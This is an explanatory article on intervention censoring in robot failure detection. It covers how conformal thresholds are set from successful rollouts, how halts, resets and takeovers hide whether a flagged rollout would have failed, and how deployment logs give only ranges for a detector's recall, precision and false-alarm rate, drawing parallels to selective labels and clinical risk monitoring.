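# Intervention censoring: how stopping a flagged robot hides whether it would have failed

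## How a robot failure detector is calibrated and what happens at an alarm

Many robots that handle objects now run on learned policies, which are neural networks that take in camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction, and output the next movements of the arm and gripper. Engineers usually train a policy by imitation, in which people steer the robot through a task many times and the network learns to reproduce their movements. These policies can work well in conditions close to their training data but can fail without warning outside them, so researchers pair them with runtime failure detectors. A detector is a second program that scores the robot's behaviour during the task and raises an alarm when the attempt looks likely to fail. An alarm normally stops the robot, so nobody can see whether it would have failed, and this loss of evidence is called intervention censoring.

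### From a rollout to an alarm

A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from the start to success, failure or a stop. The policy predicts a chunk of movements, the robot carries out the first part of it, and the policy predicts again from fresh images. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran one policy 1,000 times on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a square nut and puts it on a peg. The policy succeeded 90% of the time. It failed when the gripper never picked up the nut, the nut slipped out of the gripper, or the nut ended up tilted on the peg. Larger policies, known as vision-language-action models, start from networks pretrained on images and text and can attempt many tasks on instruction. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeeded on 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training and 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

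At each step of the rollout, the detector computes a number called the failure score. A higher score means that failure looks more likely, but the score need not be a probability, as Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Detectors differ mostly in what they base the score on. FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues built at the Toyota Research Institute, can use any of several scores; the best of them measures how unusual the current images and joint positions are compared with those in successful demonstrations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how much the members of a small ensemble of policies disagree. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection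 in Vision-Language-Action Models*, get a similar signal with less computation by adding small random changes to a single policy's weights and comparing the movements that the altered copies propose. The *SAFE* detector is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations and is trained on failed as well as successful rollouts.

The alarm goes off the first time the score passes a threshold, so if the threshold is constant, only a rollout's peak score determines whether it sets off an alarm.

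Some detectors use a threshold that changes over time. In FAIL-Detect, the threshold is the average score of past successes at that point in the task plus a margin, since a normal score may rise and fall during the task. Lee and Har keep their threshold constant because a change in conditions can speed the robot up or slow it down, so the fortieth step of one rollout may not match the fortieth step of another. With a constant threshold, whether an alarm is raised depends on the rollout's peak score. With a moving threshold, it depends on the peak of the score's excess over the average, measured in units of the margin.

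### Setting the threshold from successes

If the threshold is too low, the detector stops robots that were doing fine, and if it is too high, failures get through. Most recent detectors settle the matter by conformal calibration, which sets the threshold at a quantile of past scores. Its practical attraction is that it needs only successful rollouts. Failures can be expensive to collect, and on real hardware they can be dangerous. For a constant threshold the recipe goes like this:

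1. Run the policy in normal conditions and keep $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in building the detector.
2. Note the peak score of each one.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate to tolerate. A common choice is 0.05.
4. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up, and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest peak.

Lee and Har used 50 successes for each group of tasks in their simulated benchmark. With $\alpha = 0.05$ that gives $k = \lceil 51 \times 0.95 \rceil = 49$, so their threshold is the second-highest of the 50 peaks.

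If a new rollout succeeds and comes from the same conditions as the 50 old ones, only chance determines how the 51 peaks rank, so the new peak is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the two highest, which has probability 2/51, or 3.9%. This is below the 5% target, and rounding up ensures that the probability never exceeds the target.

The $n+1$ in the formula is a finite-sample correction that counts the new rollout in the ranking. It matters when data are scarce. With 20 successes, the plain 95% quantile is the 19th smallest peak, and the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, nearly 10% instead of the intended 5%. With the correction, $k$ is 20 and the chance is 1/21. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile with a few tens of demonstrations, and accordingly includes a warning to treat the nominal level as indicative. The correction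 also requires a minimum number of successes, which is 19 for $\alpha = 0.05$. With 18, $k$ exceeds $n$, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm can never sound. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 successes for each threshold.

If a new rollout is going to succeed and is exchangeable with the calibration successes (shuffling them together would make no statistical difference), the probability of an alarm at any point during it is at most $\alpha$. The bound covers the whole rollout, however long, because the calibration used peak scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives the same bound for a moving threshold, under the same condition.

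A detector calibrated under one set of conditions can perform poorly under another. Xu and colleagues used successful rollouts in ordinary conditions to set thresholds for two real-robot tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They then changed the scene, with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula in one task and a towel of a new colour in the other. Most of the scores they tried did worse, and at times the detector raised an alarm on nearly every rollout, including successful ones. The robot could still complete the task, but it moved more slowly and jerkily, which raised the scores of successful rollouts too. Thresholds calibrated on successes from the changed scene worked better.

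The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. If one set of 50 successes happens to have low peaks, its threshold will cause too many false alarms for as long as it is used. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this calibration method in 14 runs on a simulated benchmark. On tasks included in the calibration, the measured false-alarm rate met its target in only 57–71% of runs, depending on the target. Some of that shortfall is probably noise, since the test sets were as small as the calibration sets. On new tasks, the rate met its target in at most 21% of runs, which is too few for noise to explain.

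Conformal calibration on successes guarantees nothing about recall, the share of failures that the detector catches, because it uses no failed rollouts. A detector with random scores would satisfy the 5% bound and catch at most about one failure in twenty. Whether a real detector does better depends on how well its score separates failures from successes, which the calibration doesn't measure.

Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on failures as well as successes. Their procedure tests many candidate thresholds against both a false-alarm target and a recall target, and returns one only if the data support both. This requires more data. Even with 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes in each calibration set, the procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for most targets. On a real arm, with 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, there was too little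 data for the procedure to be worth applying.

Some published values of $\alpha$ are not tolerances in the sense of step 3. *Foresight* (2026) tries fifteen values between 0.02 and 0.90 and keeps the one with the best cross-validation accuracy, so its $\alpha$ doesn't express how many false alarms an operator will accept.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Three related rates describe how good a detector is. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 rollouts. If nobody interfered, 100 would fail and 900 would succeed, the same 90% success rate as in the nut-and-peg task. The detector raises an alarm on 80 of the rollouts that would fail and 45 of those that would succeed.

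| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of would-be failures that set off an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of would-be successes that set off an alarm (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that fall on would-be failures (80 of 125, or 64%). Conformal calibration addresses only the false-alarm rate.

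Robotics papers often report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. The hypothetical detector's balanced accuracy is 87.5%, which is rather good compared with FAIL-Detect, where the best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

It is easy to confuse precision with $1-\alpha$. *SAFE*, for instance, describes an alarm as grounds to declare a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", which at $\alpha = 0.05$ sounds like a 95% chance that the alarm is right. In the example the chance is 64%. The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all rollouts that would fail. Write $\pi$ for that share, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-alarm rate. Then Bayes' rule gives

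$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64.$$

A detector's precision depends on how often the policy fails. With the same detector and a policy that failed on 2% of rollouts, precision would drop to about 25%, and three in four alarms would interrupt a robot that was about to succeed. If the policy failed on half, precision would be 94%. Benchmarks usually contain many failures, so their precision figures are hard to apply to a workplace. Podolinsky and colleagues derive a guaranteed minimum precision of 58–71% for their detector, but the policy failed on 1,258 of the 2,180 rollouts in that benchmark, so a detector that raised an alarm on every rollout would have 58% precision.

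An alarm that sounds after the robot has dropped the cup still counts toward ordinary recall, although it comes too late to prevent the drop. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also report a version of recall that counts an alarm only if it sounds by the time the mistake becomes apparent.

Every cell of the table depends on how a rollout would have ended without intervention. To find out, researchers let the robot carry on, label each rollout as a success or a failure, and then compare the labels with the detector's alarms. The real-robot data for *SAFE* contained 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Lee and Har tested on 50 rollouts with a cup of an unfamiliar colour and computed every detector's scores offline from the stored policy inputs. Their labels include a few judgement calls, since a rollout that ended early for safety counted as a failure. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann,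 Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) scored the slower detectors on replays because those detectors couldn't keep up with a moving robot. In tests like these, an alarm has no effect on what the robot does next.

### What happens at an alarm

In deployment the alarm acts on the robot, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest response to an alarm is a halt, where the robot freezes or abandons the task. Sentinel, a monitor introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), runs two detectors side by side and ends execution as soon as either gives a warning. The second response is a reset, in which the robot backs up to an earlier position, or to the start, and tries again. The third is a human takeover. A person takes control of the arm and either finishes the job or puts the robot back on course. Seligmann and colleagues suggest this as the next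 step for their detector, possibly with the person's corrections fed back as new training data for the policy.

The choice can also depend on the kind of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector predicts a failure type, such as a missed grasp or the wrong target, along with the score. They suggest that an operator respond to the riskiest of the three most likely types. In their demonstrations, software acts in place of the operator. It pauses the policy, nudges the gripper toward the right spot and lets the policy resume. Halts, resets and takeovers all count as stops here, because the attempt that set off the alarm does not finish on its own.

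## Which outcomes a stop hides and which it leaves visible

After an alarm, a robot either keeps running or is stopped. Statisticians who study the effects of treatments use a notation called potential outcomes, which gives a symbol to the result of each option, including the one not taken. Let $Y(\text{continue})$ be 1 if the rollout would fail when left to run and 0 if it would succeed, and let $Y(\text{stop})$ be the result on the same scale after a halt, a reset or a takeover. If $D$ is the option taken, the log contains only $Y(D)$. Users of this notation call the absence of the other outcome the "fundamental problem of causal inference". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies the notation to automated decisions in courts, hospitals and welfare offices.

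Intervention censoring is the loss of $Y(\text{continue})$ because $D = \text{stop}$. An alarm is true if $Y(\text{continue}) = 1$ and false if $Y(\text{continue}) = 0$, so grading the alarm requires the missing value. If every alarm stops the robot in the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts, the log still shows 20 failures and 855 successes among the rollouts without an alarm, but the 80 true alarms and 45 false ones are recorded only as 125 stops.

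Whether a stopped robot would have failed can depend on what "left to run" means. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as a yes-or-no event over a fixed duration, for a named configuration of the robot, with no protective intervention, so the robot also runs through any later alarms. Ignoring one alarm but obeying the next would be a different option with its own outcome. The duration matters too. In the simulated rollouts in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failure was a timeout at step 220, so a longer limit could have turned some of them into successes.

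Robotics has no settled name for the problem. Yang and colleagues list it under "episodes ended by intervention". The term used here, "intervention censoring", is closer to one from hospital research. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes patients who never have the crisis that a risk score is supposed to predict, because doctors treat them in time. Other robotics papers have the same problem but don't name it, or mention it as a caveat about their labels.

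### What is lost in each kind of stop

Suppose the gripper drops a cup and the alarm goes off a second later. If the task counts any drop as a failure, $Y(\text{continue})$ was already 1 before the stop, so the stop hides nothing. If the robot may pick the cup up and try again, the stop hides whether it would have recovered. *RESCUE* gives an example in which a block slips from a loose grasp and lands in an awkward place. The policy kept trying to retrieve it until time ran out, but an observer who had stopped the robot at the drop could only have guessed that it would fail. The outcome is much easier to predict when an object falls out of the robot's reach.

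Stopping a robot at an alarm that comes before any visible error hides whether it would have failed. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm slows or hovers late in a task, which may or may not end in failure. They first ran the policy 400 times in simulation without acting on the alarms. The monitor went off in all 208 failures and in 18% of the 192 successes, or about 35 rollouts. The researchers call these false alarms "self-healing" because the policy recovered without help. If every alarm had stopped the robot, the log would have contained about 243 stops and 157 completed rollouts, all successes, and would not have shown which of the stopped rollouts would have failed.

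An alarm has to come early to prevent damage, but the earlier it stops a rollout, the less evidence there is about how the rollout would have ended. This makes the more useful alarms harder to check when a detector is in use.

Takeovers are more misleading than halts because they produce an outcome. When a person takes the controls and finishes the job, the log records a success, which is $Y(\text{stop}) = 0$. Someone who reads it as $Y(\text{continue}) = 0$ will conclude that the alarm was false, when the person may have rescued a rollout that was about to fail. A takeover can also be read the opposite way, as proof that the robot was failing. *ValueFormer* (2026) uses takeovers in this way, as labels for training a detector. On a set of 134 rollouts with 333 takeovers, adding these labels raised the detector's average precision (its precision averaged over thresholds) from 0.38 to 0.82,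 and the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%. *ValueFormer* notes that its held-out ground truth also comes from interventions. The scores therefore measure how well the detector anticipates an operator's decision to step in. If the operator sometimes stepped in needlessly, a detector would score higher by learning to flag those moments too.

A stop can also turn a success into a failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) pairs a robot policy with a supervising AI model that can interrupt it and issue new instructions, and compares the pair with the policy working alone. In 11 cases the policy succeeded alone and failed under supervision, and the supervisor intervened in all 11. One possible false alarm about a stalled robot led the supervisor to order it to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn. A log of only the supervised run would show an intervention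 followed by a failure, which looks a lot like a correct alarm that came too late.

If the system only logs an alarm, the rollout continues and $Y(\text{continue})$ becomes visible. This is true of the tests described earlier, in which researchers scored stored rollouts afterwards. It is also true of a detector that runs silently during deployment, provided nobody reacts to its alarms. Alarms that follow an earlier intervention are harder to classify. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a detector whose alarms trigger a rewrite of the robot's remaining planned movements. Alarms that recur while the system computes the rewrite, or during a cooldown period, go into a separate log and don't count as interventions. These repeat alarms hide nothing further, but the logged outcome is that of a repaired rollout, so it can't be used to check whether the first alarm was right.

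Operators also stop robots when no alarm has sounded. In *Body and Soul*, they could intervene because of a dropped object, an unsafe motion or confusion about the target. Of the 48 scenes that the policy failed to solve with or without supervision, 46 received an intervention but only 35 set off a stall alert, so at least 11 interventions came without one. Such a stop hides both whether the rollout would have failed and whether the detector would have raised an alarm a few seconds later. Counting these stops as misses could therefore make the detector look worse than it is, and excluding them could make it look better.

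### When the continuation outcome is a matter of chance

So far $Y(\text{continue})$ has been a fixed but unseen value. But many robot policies choose their movements partly at random, so the same situation can end in success or failure. Sheng and colleagues ran a policy three times, without interventions, from each of several hundred identical starting scenes in four simulated tasks. The three runs disagreed about success or failure on 39% to 60% of the scenes, depending on the task. The disagreement came entirely from the policy's random draws, since the simulator was deterministic and, when the researchers fixed those draws, three runs of 100 scenes agreed on all 100.

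The 60% figure comes from a task where a robot arm strikes a block with a hammer and succeeds 54% of the time. If the starting scene made no difference and each run had an independent 54% chance of success, three runs would have mixed outcomes in $1 - 0.54^3 - 0.46^3$, or about 75%, of scenes. The observed 60% is four-fifths of that, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in outcomes was due to chance and one-fifth depended on the scene.

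For such a policy, the question at an alarm is how likely the rollout is to fail:

$$q = \Pr[\,Y(\text{continue}) = 1 \mid \text{state at the alarm}\,].$$

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define the probability of success within the remaining time for each pair of a state and a response. Here $q$ is the probability of failure when the response is to continue, which is one minus that success probability. If alarms sound in ten rollouts at states with $q = 0.4$, about four of the rollouts will fail if left to run. No one can tell which four when the alarms sound, so no single alarm is true or false in itself. Recall and precision are still meaningful as averages over many rollouts, with each alarm counting as $q$ of a true alarm and $1-q$ of a false one.

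Even without a stop, the log holds only one draw from $q$. A flagged rollout that continues and succeeds doesn't show that the alarm was unreasonable, and a success after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. On the hammer task, 63.5% of the rollouts that failed without help succeeded when the researchers repeated them with a corrective program switched on, but 43.2% succeeded when simply run again without the program, so the first figure overstates how often the program made the difference. These reruns started from the beginning of the task, and the chance of success may be closer to 0 or 1 by the time an alarm sounds. Measuring the chance at that moment requires restoring the exact state many times, which is possible in simulation. On a real robot, small differences in contact and sensing add randomness that a log can't reproduce.

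### Selective labels and other relatives

The closest well-studied problem is selective labels, in which a past decision determines whose outcome can be observed. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Wei (2020) points out in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that lending and hiring have the same structure, since a bank sees repayment or default only on loans it makes, and an employer sees job performance only for people it hires. Leaving a robot to run corresponds to releasing the defendant or making the loan.

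A halt hides whether the robot would have failed, because nothing informative happens after it. A takeover hides this too, but it also produces an outcome of its own. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of decision. In one, an institution grants or withholds an opportunity, such as a loan. In the other, it gives protective help to people at high risk, such as tutoring for students who may fail, and wants to know what would have happened without the help. Takeovers belong to the second kind. Because the record of a takeover looks complete, an analyst may never notice that it doesn't show what the robot would have done alone.

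Bail and robot alarms also differ in who decides and on what evidence. A judge may respond to a defendant's manner, which no database records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) treats as the main difficulty that something unrecorded may affect both the decision and the outcome, so that defendants with similar records differ in ways that matter. A robot operator who stops the robot after seeing a child near the table may also be acting on unrecorded information. A detector that stops the robot automatically avoids this problem because its decision depends only on a score that the log can store.

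A different weakness of this automatic rule is that it stops every rollout whose score passes a fixed threshold, so none of them can produce a label showing whether it would have failed. Judges disagree, so some defendants released by one judge resemble others whom a colleague detained. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some court cases also have no real chance of producing a label, for example when the law makes a defendant ineligible for bail.

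The outcomes hidden by stops can be "missing at random" in the statistical sense even when the completed rollouts don't represent them. The term means that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether a label is missing is unrelated to its value. If a disk error wiped one log file in twenty, the lost outcomes would meet an even stronger condition, and the remaining files would represent them well. Stops triggered automatically by a logged score also meet the definition, because once the score is known, whether the robot stops does not depend on the outcome. But no rollouts with similar scores were completed, so none can stand in for the stopped ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore requires a second condition before it gives a single estimate, which is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed (known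 as positivity or overlap). Where the decision-maker sees more than the record contains, the paper gives ranges instead.

Verification bias in medical research is the reverse of this problem. When a screening test is positive, doctors usually order a definitive one, such as a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. Few people with a negative result have a biopsy, so a study may never record the cancers that screening missed. In the example of 1,000 rollouts, such a study would record the 80 true alarms and 45 false ones but provide little information about the 875 rollouts without an alarm. The deployment log of a robot that stops at every alarm shows the 20 missed failures but not which of the 125 alarms were true. Standard corrections for verification bias therefore need adapting, although the underlying idea of estimating unseen outcomes from comparable seen ones is the same.

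The word "censoring" comes from the study of waiting times. If a robot has worked for 30 seconds without finishing when an observer leaves, its completion time is right-censored, meaning the observer knows only that it exceeds 30 seconds. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014), which predicts heart disease from health records that cover patients for unequal periods, found that ignoring censoring made the predicted risks badly wrong. The paper's correction assumes that the time a record ends is unrelated to when the illness would occur. A fixed time limit for a robot nearly meets this assumption because it applies regardless of how the robot is doing. An alarm does not, because it stops the rollouts that look worst. Treating such a stop as ordinary right-censoring would assume that the stopped robot had the same prospects as the ones still working.

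### How a benchmark counts a stop

Anyone who reports a success rate has to decide how to count stopped rollouts. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) states its choice explicitly for a benchmark in which a real robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Its main quantity is $T$, the time needed to place an item. $T$ is infinite, meaning that the robot never succeeds, if the item falls outside the workspace, lies dropped on the table when the rollout ends, or was being handled when the operator pressed the safety stop. The paper treats timeouts as right-censored, on the grounds that "the policy was working when we stopped watching it".

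An item on the floor is an observed failure, but a safety stop hides the outcome, because the arm might have missed the obstacle and placed the item a moment later. Counting the stop as a permanent failure still makes sense for ranking policies, since a policy shouldn't gain from behaviour so alarming that a person had to intervene. If the stop were right-censored, the policy would gain, because the standard estimator would give the stopped item the same chance of success as items still in progress.

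The rule would be a poor one for judging a failure detector. It assigns $Y(\text{continue}) = 1$ to every stop, so if alarms triggered the stops, every alarm would count as correct and precision would be 100%, however bad the detector. In PhAIL, an operator who doesn't know which policy is running makes the stops, and PhAIL does not use them to evaluate detectors.

The convention for counting safety stops affects more than a tenth of the rollouts of SmolVLA, the weakest of the four policies, but hardly any of those of a policy called ACT. The paper's breakdown of failures lists safety stops in 12.2% of SmolVLA's rollouts and none of ACT's, while its main results table gives 18.6% and 2.0%. Timeouts were far more common, at 64% to 89% of rollouts, so the decision to censor them affects the overall scores more.

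*Habilis-β* (2026) instead counts timeouts and emergency stops together. Its robots repeat a task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and the log records an intervention whenever a cycle exceeds its time limit or an operator aborts the run. This suits the paper's aim of measuring how long a robot can work without human help, and it requires no guess about how an aborted run would have ended.

Yang and colleagues report a range for the failure rate instead of filling in the missing outcomes. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts end in a known failure and $m$ end in an intervention with the outcome unresolved, the share that would have failed lies between $k/n$ and $(k+m)/n$. With 500 rollouts, no known failures and 12 interventions, the range is 0 to 2.4%. This range describes only those 500 rollouts and doesn't include sampling error. If all 12 are counted as failures and the rollouts are independent,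 the upper bound on the policy's underlying failure rate is about 3.9% at 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues also warn against narrowing the range by describing a stop as precautionary, since an operator's caution is not evidence that the rollout would have ended safely.

Each of these conventions is defensible for some purpose, but a reader can switch between them only if the log distinguishes the different endings. PhAIL treats lost items, safety stops and timeouts as separate endings, reports the rates of the first two for each policy, and publishes the video and telemetry of every rollout.

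## What deployment logs can and cannot say about a detector's accuracy

PhAIL and Habilis-β each count stops in a way that suits the measurement of policies. The choice matters much more for a detector, because the stops are its alarms. In the earlier example, if every alarm stops the robot and nothing else does, the log of 1,000 rollouts contains 125 stops, 20 failures and 855 successes. To calculate recall, precision and the false-alarm rate from this log, an evaluator has to decide how to count the 125 stops.

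### Three ways to count the stops

| | Stops dropped | Stops counted as failures | Stops counted as successes | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 86% | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 5% |
| Precision | no value | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Policy's failure rate | 2.3% | 14.5% | 2.0% | 10% |

Dropping the stopped rollouts leaves 875, none of which had an alarm. Recall is therefore 0 of 20, the false-alarm rate is 0 of 855, and precision is undefined. Lenders often do the same thing with loan applications. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the "known good-bad" approach, in which a lender tests a credit score only on the applicants it accepted and treats them as if they were everyone who applied, and warns that the results can be highly misleading. In the robot log, a recall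 of 0% is obviously wrong, but the 2.3% failure rate looks plausible, and someone could easily quote it as a 97.7% success rate for a policy that would succeed 90% of the time without the stops.

Counting the stops as failures gives 145 failures, 125 of them with an alarm. Recall is then 86%, and precision is 100%, as it would be for any detector. If the 125 alarms had gone off at random, about 12 or 13 of them would have fallen on would-be failures, but the false-alarm rate calculated from the log would still be 0 and the recall about 59%.

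If a person takes over after every stop and finishes the job, the stops count as successes. All 125 alarms then look false, and the false-alarm rate is 125 of 980, or 12.8%. Under this rule, the detector looks worse as operators get better at rescuing the robot.

Real logs often mix halts marked as failures with successful takeovers. If 50 alarms led to such halts and 75 led to successful takeovers, the calculated precision would be 40%. That figure reflects how the operators responded, not whether the alarms were right.

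### The range that the log supports

Let $x$ be the number of stopped rollouts that would have failed. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{x}{x+20}, \quad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{125-x}{980-x}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{x}{125}, \quad \text{failure rate} = \frac{x+20}{1000}.$$

The log is consistent with every whole-number value of $x$ from 0 to 125. Recall can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 86%, the false-alarm rate from 0 to 12.8%, precision from 0 to 100%, and the policy's failure rate from 2% to 14.5%. The last column of the table shows the figures for the true value, $x = 80$. Counting every stop as a success gives one end of each range and counting every stop as a failure gives the other, so neither rule is a neutral guess.

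Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data can only narrow it to a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* treats worst-case ranges like these as the special case in which the analyst assumes nothing about the unseen outcomes. A log of a million rollouts in the same proportions would remove the sampling error at each end, but it would give the same ranges.

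All four measures depend on the same unknown, $x$, so outside information about one of them narrows the others. Suppose engineers tested the policy before deployment and believe it still fails between 8% and 12% of the time. Then $x$ lies between 60 and 100, recall between 75% and 83%, and precision between 48% and 80%. The range for recall is fairly narrow because recall changes slowly once $x$ is much larger than the 20 known misses.

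The conformal guarantee could also serve as outside information. If the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, then $x$ is at least 80, precision at least 64% and recall at least 80%. But this argument is circular if engineers are using the log to check the calibration. Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set in ordinary conditions could flag nearly every rollout after the scene changed, so the guarantee is least reliable after such changes, which is when engineers most need to check it.

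A weaker assumption is that the detector is at least as good as chance, meaning flagged rollouts would fail at least as often as unflagged ones. This raises the lower limits only to 12.5% for recall and 2.3% for precision.

With an allowance for sampling error, a log can show that false alarms are rare enough or that recall is too low, without any further assumptions. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is the number of stops divided by the stops plus the unflagged successes. If a detector's log contained 40 stops, 20 failures and 940 successes, the false-alarm rate could be at most 40 of 980, or 4.1%, so the detector would meet a 5% target however the stopped rollouts would have ended. Recall also has an upper limit, which is 86% for the detector in the running example, so a manufacturer's claim of 95% recall would be false. But the lower limits on recall and the false-alarm rate are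 0 in any such log with at least one missed failure, so the log can't show that recall is high enough or that false alarms are too common.

Operators can also use the log to estimate the chance that a rollout with no alarm will fail. The estimate is 20 of 875, or 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 3.5%. This estimate is correct only if nobody stops unflagged rollouts. If operators had noticed 15 of the 20 misses and stepped in, the log would contain 5 failures in 860 completed rollouts, and the rate would appear to be 0.6%.

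### Lowering and raising the threshold

Engineers can use such a log to find out what a lower threshold would do, without knowing whether the 125 stopped rollouts would have failed. They count how many of the 875 completed rollouts had a peak score high enough to set off an alarm at the lower threshold. If 40 did, and 10 of those failed, then the lower threshold catches 10 more failures and raises 30 more false alarms per 1,000 rollouts, so 25% of the additional alarms are correct.

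The changes in recall and false-alarm rate both depend on the unknown $x$. The 10 additional catches raise recall by $10/(x+20)$, which could be anything from 7 to 50 percentage points. The false-alarm rate rises by $30/(980-x)$, which is between 3.1 and 3.5 points. The logs therefore determine the rise in the false-alarm rate almost exactly, but they give the benefit of lowering the threshold only as a count.

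If engineers had set a higher threshold, some of the 125 stopped rollouts would have continued, but the log doesn't show how they would have ended or what their later scores would have been. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the robot stops when the score reaches 0.61. If the robot had continued, the score might have fallen back to 0.4 or climbed to 0.9. Engineers considering a threshold of 0.8 therefore know only that it would raise at most 125 alarms, and at least as many as there were stops where the score jumped straight past 0.8. These gaps in the log are one reason a threshold can drift when engineers keep resetting it from deployment data.

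The asymmetry reverses when the question is whether stopping helps. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) simulates a randomized trial in which judges in one arm receive alerts about some defendants and judges in the other arm receive none. The alert system in the trial flagged 28.1% of people, while two modified systems flagged 80.2% and 45.6%. Judges in the trial received no alerts about many of the newly flagged people, so the trial can only give a range for the effect of the modified systems. Similarly, a robot log shows that 10 of the 40 rollouts newly flagged by a lower threshold failed, but not how many of those 10 an operator would have saved or how many of the 30 successes a stop would have spoiled.

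### Monitoring only the cases that nobody treated

Hospitals face a similar problem when clinicians treat patients flagged by a program, because no one sees what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's chance of developing septic shock under standard care. Its warnings make clinicians more likely to give antibiotics. A hospital could check the predictions using only patients who received standard care, much as an engineer might check a detector using only completed rollouts.

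Feng and colleagues show that this can work, but only for some measures. The misclassification rate and the AUC are marginal measures, meaning they average over the whole population. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who falls ill scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Both measures depend on the mix of scores among the patients counted, and treatment removes mostly high-scoring patients. In one simulation, the classifier and the disease stayed the same, but clinicians began to follow the predictions more closely after the 200th patient. A monitor that tracked the unadjusted misclassification rate signalled a fault far more often than it should have.

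In the robot example, the detector gets 65 of 1,000 rollouts wrong (20 misses and 45 false alarms), an error rate of 6.5%. Only the 20 misses are visible among the 875 completed rollouts, so the error rate looks like 2.3%. If operators begin to ignore two alarms in five, chosen at random, another 50 rollouts run to the end, of which 32 fail and 18 succeed. Those 18 successes are false alarms that are now visible, so the apparent error rate nearly doubles to 38 of 925, or 4.1%, although the detector has not changed.

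Feng and colleagues recommend conditional measures instead, such as the share of patients at each risk score who fall ill under standard care. A hospital can track this share in untreated patients, without correcting for who received treatment, if either of two conditions holds.

One is conditional exchangeability, which requires that, among patients with the same score, those whom clinicians treat would have fared the same under standard care as those they leave alone. This is true if clinicians base the decision only on the score, but not if they also react to something the record leaves out, such as a patient's colour.

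The other is time-constant selection bias. Here the untreated patients may differ from the rest, as long as the difference stays the same over time. Suppose 20% of untreated patients with a certain score fall ill, while 28% of all patients with that score would fall ill without treatment. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 25% and the 8-point gap hasn't changed, the rate for all patients without treatment has risen to 33%. A hospital that relied on the untreated patients would underestimate the rate both times, but it would measure the 5-point increase correctly.

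Either condition can hold even if some kinds of patient are always treated. If clinicians always treat patients with high scores, the monitor's false alarms stay rare, but it can't detect a change that affects only those patients. In simulations by Feng and colleagues where the risk changed most among high-scoring patients, the monitor took longer to detect the change when clinicians trusted the predictions more. An alternative method, which weights each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated, never detected the change when trust was high, even though it used the true probabilities.

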